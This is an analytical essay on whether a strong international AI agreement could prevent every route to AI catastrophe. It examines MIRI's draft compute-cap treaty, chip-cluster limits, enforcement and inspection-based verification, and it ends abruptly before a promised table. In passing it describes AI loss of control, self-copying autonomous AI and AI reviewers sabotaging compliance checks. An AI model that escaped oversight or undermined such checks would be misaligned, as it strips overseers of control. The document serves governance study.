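# Would strong international coordination on AI prevent every kind of AI catastrophe?

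## The claim that one agreement could block every route to catastrophe

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement in which states agree on how governments and companies may build or use advanced AI. These arrangements range from common testing standards, which require little of the parties, to a treaty that bans everyone from building systems above a set limit. Supporters of strict agreements think advanced AI could kill a large share of humanity or cause a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them add that a strict agreement would also protect against dangers other than the one that worries them most. The strongest version of this view is that a single agreement could prevent every kind of AI catastrophe if it bound the right countries and they kept to it.

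The claim matters because of an older argument that AI catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough to bring it about, so removing one leaves the rest in place. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of leading to one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Closing one route completely lowers the total to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, a reduction of about a sixth.

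An agreement that reduced the risk from every route could greatly lower the total. If it cut each of the five routes from 10% to 2%, the total risk would fall from 41% to under 10%. An agreement that closed three routes entirely and did nothing about the other two would only lower it to 19%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, and writers on both sides of the argument know it. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) makes an early version of the argument. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive work. The post covers only loss of control, not misuse. It lists many things that must all go right to avoid ruin: a leading developer needs enough time, its researchers must see every lethal technical problem in advance, and its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. So8res put the chance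 of ruin above 90% but admitted that the items on the list are correlated, and that the whole argument could fail if humanity soon becomes far more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. A binding agreement between rival powers, if it worked, would be strong evidence of that competence.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious about adding up the risks from different routes. They treat the routes as distinct but interacting, and decline to estimate the total risk. They argue that blocking an essential step reduces the risk on that route, but that any conclusion about overall risk also requires checking the alternative routes and the weaknesses that several routes share.

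### Five routes

Published lists of the routes to AI catastrophe overlap heavily. RAND, a US policy research organisation, says the perceived risks of an AGI race include an uncontrolled AGI, non-experts misusing the technology to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that escalates to conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four routes, and other writers add a fifth.

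In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and are capable enough that people cannot correct or stop them. Barnett and Scher think this is the default result if developers soon build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), and that it would probably end in human extinction.

In misuse, people deliberately or carelessly cause mass harm with an AI system that works as designed. The usual example is a small group that makes a biological weapon with a model's help.

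AI could lead to great-power war even if nobody lost control of a system and no terrorist obtained one. For example, a government that fears a rival's AI will soon destroy its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might strike while it still can.

Power concentration means that a few people, or one state, use AI to take control of a country or the world. An AI workforce would make this easier, since it might not leak, resign or refuse orders the way human officials sometimes do. Lock-in happens when that control, or some other harmful set of values or conditions, becomes so stable that nobody can undo it.

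Gradual disempowerment can happen without a seizure of power. Companies, armies and governments hand work and decisions to AI because it performs better or costs less and their competitors are doing the same, until people have lost their influence and any realistic way to recover it. Delegation alone is not enough to cause this, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the systems, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

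A measure against one of these dangers can worsen another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, describes one such conflict. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties could reduce misuse, but it could also concentrate power, which is a reason to spread the models widely and keep several companies in competition. The writer worries most about concentration, and so wants restrictions to be narrow and to address specific, measurable risks. The writer also guesses that if things do go badly, the cause will be many smaller failures combined rather than a single event, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on one barrier.

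### What an agreement would act on

A restraint regime is an international arrangement that limits how anyone builds advanced AI, checks whether the parties comply and acts against violators. The claim requires strong coordination, meaning a restraint regime that binds at least the United States and China, that its parties verify and enforce, and that lasts for years. Residual risk is the risk of catastrophe that remains while such a regime is working.

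Most proposals regulate training. Developers train a model by using specialised chips, thousands of them for the most advanced systems, to adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it needs far fewer chips. Researchers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Governments find training compute convenient to regulate because the chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and large numbers of them are hard to hide.

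An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A limit on training therefore affects future models but does not remove those already in circulation.

### Ratings of the alternatives

Barnett and Scher come closest to testing the claim against each route to catastrophe. Both are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. They describe four directions world politics could take.

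In the first scenario, states build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work, which Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, and later use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. In the second, a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere else. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little state intervention, which was close to the situation when Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers slow one another's AI programmes by threatening to damage them. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments of how much of each risk a scenario carries.

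| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt has the best overall ratings. It is the only scenario rated low for loss of control and the only one rated low for war. The halt, the National Project and Threat of Sabotage all rate low for misuse. No scenario rates low for lock-in, where the halt has the same rating as Light-Touch. So even advocates of a halt do not expect it to improve on the world of 2025 on all four counts.

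Barnett and Scher explain the "mid" by saying that someone could abuse the power to shut down AI projects for authoritarian ends. They think a treaty with the same obligations for everyone and collective enforcement carries less of this danger than a halt that one dominant state imposes on the rest. This comparison does not settle whether a halt of any kind concentrates more power than no halt.

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, which they say follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. The ratings are not based on a model, survey or forecast, and "low" has no percentage attached. They also assume that states have managed to set up the halt. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of doing so separately, among the drawbacks, where they also acknowledge that a halt is not a complete strategy. They leave open how far powerful models could spread before an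 Off Switch became unworkable, although the low rating for misuse partly depends on the answer. The ratings do not cover gradual disempowerment.

Scher and colleagues repeat the broader claim in their draft treaty, which would cap training compute worldwide. Their main motive is misalignment, but they write that a halt would also be an effective tool against geopolitical destabilisation, mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't fear misaligned AI might still support it. This is not fully independent support for the claim, because they cite Barnett and Scher's agenda, and both Barnett and Scher are among the treaty's four authors. They also concede that the treaty would create some pathways for authoritarian risk, though they think it would create fewer than the current course.

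In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith guesses that counting the other dangers of AI strengthens the overall case for restraint. He works at Anthropic, one of the companies an international agreement would restrain, but writes for himself. He makes an exception for power concentration, because international restraint tends to centralise control over AI, especially if it allows some safety research and approved development to continue. He finds it unclear whether certain kinds of restraint would raise or lower that risk.

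### Where a halt is the wrong choice

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies. Cooperative Development relies on regulation and shared defensive technology. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, perhaps with allies, races to build aligned AI first. A Global Moratorium slows or stops development above a certain capability. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario once, whereas this paper's ranking depends on two unknowns: how hard alignment is, and how soon AI will be able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

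The moratorium is the best option when alignment is very hard and time is short, because it then makes no difference who builds the system first. When time is very short, it also has advantages if alignment is easier, because it reduces the risks of misuse and conflict between states. If there are decades to spare, the authors prefer Cooperative Development however hard alignment is, partly because it leaves no single project or authority whose corruption would be catastrophic.

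They call the moratorium the safest of the three strategies and the hardest to implement, and they warn that a failed one may be much worse than no attempt. If the most careful developers obey and the careless ones do not, the careful ones lose the lead they would have used for safety and defence. They also say that their three strategies address war, misuse and misalignment, but not every social or economic problem that AI could produce.

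### The arithmetic of total risk

A good rating for a working regime gives only part of the total, because the regime may never exist. Let p be the probability that strong coordination comes about and holds, r(regime) the residual risk under it, and r(no regime) the risk without it. Then:

total risk = p × r(regime) + (1 − p) × r(no regime)

In this illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a regime and 10% with one. If the probability p that the regime is in place is 10%, the total risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. If p is 50%, the total is 20%. The same treaty therefore reduces the risk by two percentage points in the first case and ten in the second.

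When p is low, improving the treaty's contents hardly helps. With p at 10%, even a regime with no residual risk would leave the total risk at 27%. Doubling p to 20% while keeping the flawed regime would bring it to 26%.

The formula ignores the harm a failed attempt could do. Suppose that trying for a moratorium and failing raises the risk from 30% to 33%, for the reason that SammyDMartin and colleagues give. If p, the chance of success, is 10%, the total risk becomes 30.7%, slightly higher than the 30% if nobody had tried. On these numbers, the attempt reduces the total risk only if its chance of success is above about 13%. That threshold would be lower if failure did less harm or if a regime reduced the risk by more.

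Governments able to conclude such an agreement and keep it for years would probably have handled AI better than average even without a treaty. The gap of 20 percentage points between the two risk figures may therefore overstate how much the treaty itself reduces the risk.

The value of p also isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on what each side expects of the other. Carlsmith illustrates this with two rival countries. A country estimates a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to rush, it has good reason to rush as well. If it expects restraint, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so it may well prefer to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A government convinced that the other side will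 cheat can therefore help cause the race.

Whether one agreement could block every route thus depends on three things that need testing against evidence. The first is which of the five routes a working regime would close, which it would only narrow, and whether it would widen any. The second is enforcement, because if members can cheat unnoticed, the remaining risk is almost as high as with no regime. The third is how likely the United States, China and enough other states are to join and stay in.

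## A draft treaty that would halt frontier training

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that would create a prohibition regime, a restraint regime that forbids everyone to train models beyond a set limit. Each of its fifteen articles has notes that explain the drafting choices and name earlier treaties that did something similar. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody could train much better ones until governments judged it safe, which they think could take decades.

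*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit Scher and colleagues later chose, and regulating those above 10²¹. It leaves most details of implementation to later talks. The parties would report large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith over an agency to enforce the cap. It is stricter than the newer draft in one respect, because it forbids possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which MIRI's *Summary* of the newer draft gives as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

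### Two governments with a veto

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus. It appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day, and either member can veto what the agency proposes. The head can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

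An earlier version spread this power more widely. It appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its council had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and made most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that fewer members can change the rules faster.

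A drawback of the smaller council is that either government can block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on its own territory, because these inspections need the Council's consensus. Under the earlier version, a majority could have ordered one. The consensus rule also appears to cover a formal finding that someone has broken the agreement. The two governments can therefore discipline a third country together. To enforce the agreement against each other, they would depend on their own intelligence services, which the draft expects them to use, and on their willingness to act alone.

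### The limits on training

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, by companies and governments alike. The Technical Body can grant exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and hand over its code and data for supervised review. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.

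The draft treaty limits the number of operations used to train a model, because that number is easy to define and measure. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

They also put the cap below the level developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and says the compute used for the most demanding models is growing about fivefold a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Of the four that name a threshold, Scher and colleagues' is the lowest, and the other three would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

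A separate limit bans post-training, which is further training of a model after the main run, above 10²³ FLOP, and it covers models that predate the agreement. The authors count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft leaves the published copies in use, but the authors hope governments could stop people from greatly improving them.

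### Why the limit is sixteen chips

A ban on large training runs would do little if people could carry them out in secret. The draft therefore requires any group of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The threshold of sixteen H100s follows from the training cap of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second (990 trillion, at 16-bit precision), so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, on chips that are busy half the time. The other thresholds scale in proportion.

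| Threshold in the draft | Rule above it | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | 2 years |

A higher limit would shorten these times. A hundred H100s would reach the cap in under four months and a thousand in twelve days. A lower limit would lengthen them, but inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips. The authors think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. The limit of sixteen is already in the range where they doubt that inspectors could find everything. They concede it may have to fall to eight, which is the level *If Anyone Builds It* treats as clearly safe.

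The middle row of the table shows that sixteen unmonitored chips, which anyone may own, could be used to exceed the post-training limit in about ten weeks. This would be illegal, but no inspector would see it. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing people from training a new large model than from improving an existing one with published weights.

Someone might also try to combine many small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over a network. It also forbids research on training methods that would work across scattered sites.

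### Existing chips, new chips and exports

Each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters above the limit, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Some proposals would track only newly made chips, since production is growing so fast that old chips will soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues reject this because a hidden stock large enough for one dangerous training run is a problem however many chips exist elsewhere.

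Declared chips are dangerous too if their owner decides to cheat openly. By the same arithmetic as before, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ cap in about three hours. In two months they would complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the research group Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's model Grok 4. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to go from breaking the rules to having the forbidden capability. The authors think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they count on monitoring and a fast response to make up for the shorter warning.

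Warning time shortens further as computing power grows during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a following one. As compute accumulates, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. For this reason, Article VI lets the Council limit yearly chip production, but it does not specify the limit.

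The same article would let members buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, even between members. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory turns out chips for much longer, and a country might join, build up an industry and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial for both chips and equipment, which would give them a reason to join. In a separate reply to critics, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could restrain outsiders without worldwide membership.

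### Why the draft also restricts research

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. It weakens any fixed cap, because a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model each year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The time for a legal run to catch up with a larger run from the past is then:

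years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(*g*)

Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times 10²⁴ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found *g* to be 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3 to 60. The table also shows how long it would take, at each rate, for one H100 to do the work of the sixteen that the draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A legal run matches Grok 4 after | One H100 does the work of sixteen after |
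|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 3× | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 8 months |

Grok 4 already exists, so matching it would not be a catastrophe in itself, but from then on legal training would produce models more capable than Grok 4. Scher and colleagues worry more about the last column. To keep the same safety margin, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on the size of privately owned clusters. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so if the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach home computers in roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

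These projections assume that past rates would continue under a cap, which may be a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that much of the measured improvement in methods came from applying them in ever larger training runs. If so, a cap would slow the erosion even without a ban on research. The past rate is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how much capability rose each year for a fixed training budget, and its estimates differ by a factor of sixteen.

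Miotti's treaty dealt with the problem by having the parties meet at least once a year to review the cap, with the understanding that they would have to lower it. Scher and colleagues keep adjustable thresholds but think adjusting them is too slow on its own, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once. With yearly reviews, the parties would notice a jump like that too late.

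Article VIII therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, making AI chips, and designing more powerful or more efficient chips. It includes efficient chips because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. The Technical Body would sort the work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which members could not fund, publish, teach or host. Each country would set up an agency to track the research and punish violations. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

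The paper argues that this is enforceable because few people can push the frontier forward. It estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Barnett, who helped draft restrictions of this kind, points out that the number of human experts will matter much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

### From questions to military force

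Enforcement starts when any member raises a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Article XII defines those actions. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a member may sabotage the violator's project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its AI hardware by military means. The attacker must publicly announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate,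 and the Council reviews whether each action is necessary and proportionate.

A member doesn't need the Council's permission to act, which partly makes up for the veto that each of the two leading governments holds. The threshold for action is also fairly low, because Article II treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A secret run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which would have been ordinary commercial work before the agreement, could in principle justify an attack as a last resort.

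This matters for the risk of war. MIRI argues that a state that fears a rival's superintelligence may attack even without a treaty, and that inspections, deadlines and agreed steps give it other things to try first. This argument is strongest when the violator is a small country that the United States and China can pressure together, and much weaker when the violator is one of those two. Both have nuclear weapons, and either might break a promise not to retaliate if its own data centres were struck. A treaty could reduce the risk of a war caused by an AI race but still start a war over enforcement, and Scher and colleagues don't try to estimate how the two risks compare.

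A country can leave with twelve months' notice. It must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after leaving. The authors acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that states could add, such as switches that let each of the two powers permanently shut off the other's chips.

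### How governments could lose the option

The draft assumes, among other things, that chips can be traced and that existing models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. In August 2026, Barnett examined how those conditions could disappear before governments decided to act. He lists fifteen developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Developments | Almost impossible to reverse |
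|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; operators who defeat monitoring | None |
| Erosion of training thresholds | Training across scattered sites; algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and inference scaling; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing AI that can run and copy itself autonomously | All three |
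| Loss of political feasibility | Dependence on AI; company influence; refusal of verification; weak deterrence; geopolitical change | None |

Inference scaling means getting better results from a finished model by running it for longer. Inference scaling and algorithmic progress are both rated almost impossible to reverse, because it is hard to make people forget a known method.

Dangerous models are hard to control because a frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk, so even a developer who deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival. Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as what they train, even on clusters small enough to escape the sixteen-chip limit.

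Barnett's definition of a dangerous model covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified into either. The draft's permissive treatment of existing models therefore depends on the judgment that none of them meets this definition. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence just by running. A year later Barnett listed the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could remove the option of restraint.

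The ratings are his own, and he does not say how close any of the developments is. He argues that nobody can know in advance where the points of no return lie, so he recommends acting early. His immediate proposals do not include a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, follow AI capabilities closely and start talking to each other.

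### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that the draft gives governments tools an authoritarian would like, including a register of computing power and files on researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse because, if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

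The comparison assumes a superintelligence that does what its owners want, yet the authors expect developers to fail at building one. Readers who share their pessimism about alignment should fear extinction far more than a tyranny of ten people, so for them the risk of concentrated power adds little to the case for the treaty. The comparison is persuasive to readers who are more optimistic about alignment, but they have less reason to want a halt.

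The treaty's drafters say that research bans are normally a bad idea and that they would rather not propose one. They include one because, they argue, capabilities grow through both compute and methods, so a limit on compute alone would fail. They hope the ban could be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, though perhaps somewhat broad within it. Whether that is possible depends on where officials draw the line between general and specific research, which the draft leaves to the Technical Body. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how governments could check compliance, also takes no position on where the line should be. It could be hard to draw, because a more efficient training method developed for a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

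Another objection, which the authors accept, is that the scheme depends on developers continuing to build AI with huge numbers of specialised chips. They cite reasoning models, which become more capable when run for longer, as an early sign that this may be changing. They believe the draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but that delay weakens it. Its research rules can extend to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. But the authors admit that intelligence services could easily miss such a project, because it might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

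The most obvious obstacle is political will. MIRI concedes that there is not enough of it, but replies that many policies looked impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion made them possible. It suggests starting with modest steps, such as a joint American and Chinese pledge not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Countries would exchange information confidentially and test monitoring methods before agreeing to any binding limits. Public opinion in the United States gives this some support. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that President Trump opposes any binding AI regulation.

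Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, expects a disaster to force governments to act, but he does not expect a treaty. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also thinks the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist yet. Where inspectors cannot establish what a site's chips are doing, Article VII of the draft requires the operator to switch them off. The halt could then begin before good monitoring existed, but people would lose many of the AI services that the draft was meant to preserve.

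## Detecting violations through chips and laboratory inspections

Many people share Harris's doubt that anyone could confirm a Chinese halt, usually because the tools for checking a rival's computing without exposing its secrets are immature. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), Choussat and Khoja, who work at the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reply that governments could start without those tools. About a week before the essay appeared, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

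Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They would walk through offices and data centres, question staff and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. Most AI companies, they say, already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. A government would mainly have to make the companies share these records.

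### What inspectors could see inside a company

A company that uses its own models to design their successors runs a great deal of inference, which from outside the building can look much like answering customers' questions. An inspector who can read the code and the messages about it has a good chance of telling the two apart. Choussat and Khoja care most about this case because they fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can oversee.

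Inspectors would first check whether the jobs that use the most compute are research into new capabilities. They could enforce limits on how long AI agents work unsupervised and on how much compute a company spends running models internally. They could make sure that people, rather than AI systems, decide when to start a training run or release a model. They would measure how much each round of post-training improved a model and look at which skills the training data targeted. Governments could then allow some post-training, such as safety training and narrow work in medicine, and stop the rest.

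Choussat and Khoja cite no trial of these methods. Because the volume of records would be enormous, they suggest that inspectors search them with AI, using either the company's own agents or trusted outside systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes two problems with the similar idea of having AI review company code. Inspectors must be sure that the AI reviews the right code every time, and that it is competent and isn't sabotaging the check. Using the inspected company's own agents would make the second problem worse.

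### The secrets it would expose

Choussat and Khoja accept that inspections would let auditors from each country's main rival see its AI companies' unreleased research, training methods and business plans. They argue that this would change little, because secrets already leak. Staff move between companies, publish their work and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and a determined state can recruit insiders or break into networks.

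That may be true of individual ideas, but governments might still refuse. They can fight espionage, but they would have to tolerate access they had granted. The country with the better methods would also lose more. In Gan's model, the lagging country advances partly by picking up methods from the leader. If its inspectors carried methods home, it would be closer to the frontier when it decided to break the agreement.

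Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, put much less weight on checks based on personnel, which they consider quick to set up but too insecure and perhaps too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. They concluded in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, though states probably could after five years of serious effort.

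Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work, so any check must protect the secrets. Choussat and Khoja expect a shock, such as mass unemployment or AI-enabled terrorism, to make both governments willing to give up some secrets. If they are right, inspections could begin quickly. Otherwise, an agreement has to wait for technology that can check compliance without revealing secrets.

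### Counting chips

Whole-lab inspection only covers laboratories the inspectors know about. To find others, Choussat and Khoja propose getting production and sales records from chipmakers and comparing them with the compute that known projects declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides chip monitoring into three tasks: tracking new chips, controlling chips already being monitored, and finding hidden chips. According to the paper, existing proposals are technically sufficient for the first two, although some details remain unsolved. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail.

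New chips are easier to track because few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could stop production. If it worked, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

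Finding one secret site would be difficult. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 0.3% of that remainder.

A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has individually identified large data centres that together hold about 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a government with inspectors and legal powers should do better.

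### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a chip is, the surest way to control it is to cut its power. Most of the technical research aims to avoid shutting chips down, so that people can keep using AI while others check that nobody is training a forbidden model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, network taps that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

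Each layer is meant to check the same four things: whether the owner described its computing truthfully, whether that computing obeyed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether undeclared chips exist. Baker and colleagues point out that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest of these checks catches it, since a violator would choose to exploit that one.

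The simplest way to tell training from inference is to look at broad measurements such as power draw. Baker and colleagues think this could help but is too coarse for a rule that allows some kinds of training and forbids others. In a more exact method, the owner declares what it ran, and inspectors rerun random pieces on chips they trust and compare the results. They then check whether the total declared work matches the amount that sensors suggest the site performed.

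Harack and colleagues describe how to check for violations without requiring a company to hand over its model. While its chips are working, the company produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that commits it to the data without revealing the data. Later it sends the data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard. Software there confirms that the data matches the string and tests it against the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

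Measurements from outside a chip are imprecise, which matters when the limit is as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. If inspectors could account for the work of a 100,000-chip site only to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained. Those chips could reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect the work of thousands of chips over several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform more than twenty times as many operations as the cap allows. Their methods therefore suit a looser limit than the draft's, unless they become much more precise.

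### Hidden sites and the time to react

Breakout time determines how fast detection has to work. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from enough material for a bomb. For AI the condition is:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to stop the violator < breakout time

The other parties can't prevent the result of a violation if they learn of it too late, however good their evidence is. The draft treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself, so a three-day breakout would be over before the explanation was due.

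The table shows how long unmonitored sites of different sizes would take to complete two training runs, assuming the speed per chip used in the draft treaty's arithmetic. The last column gives the result in *How to Catch a GPU* for detection from the air or from space, assuming nobody has tried to hide the site.

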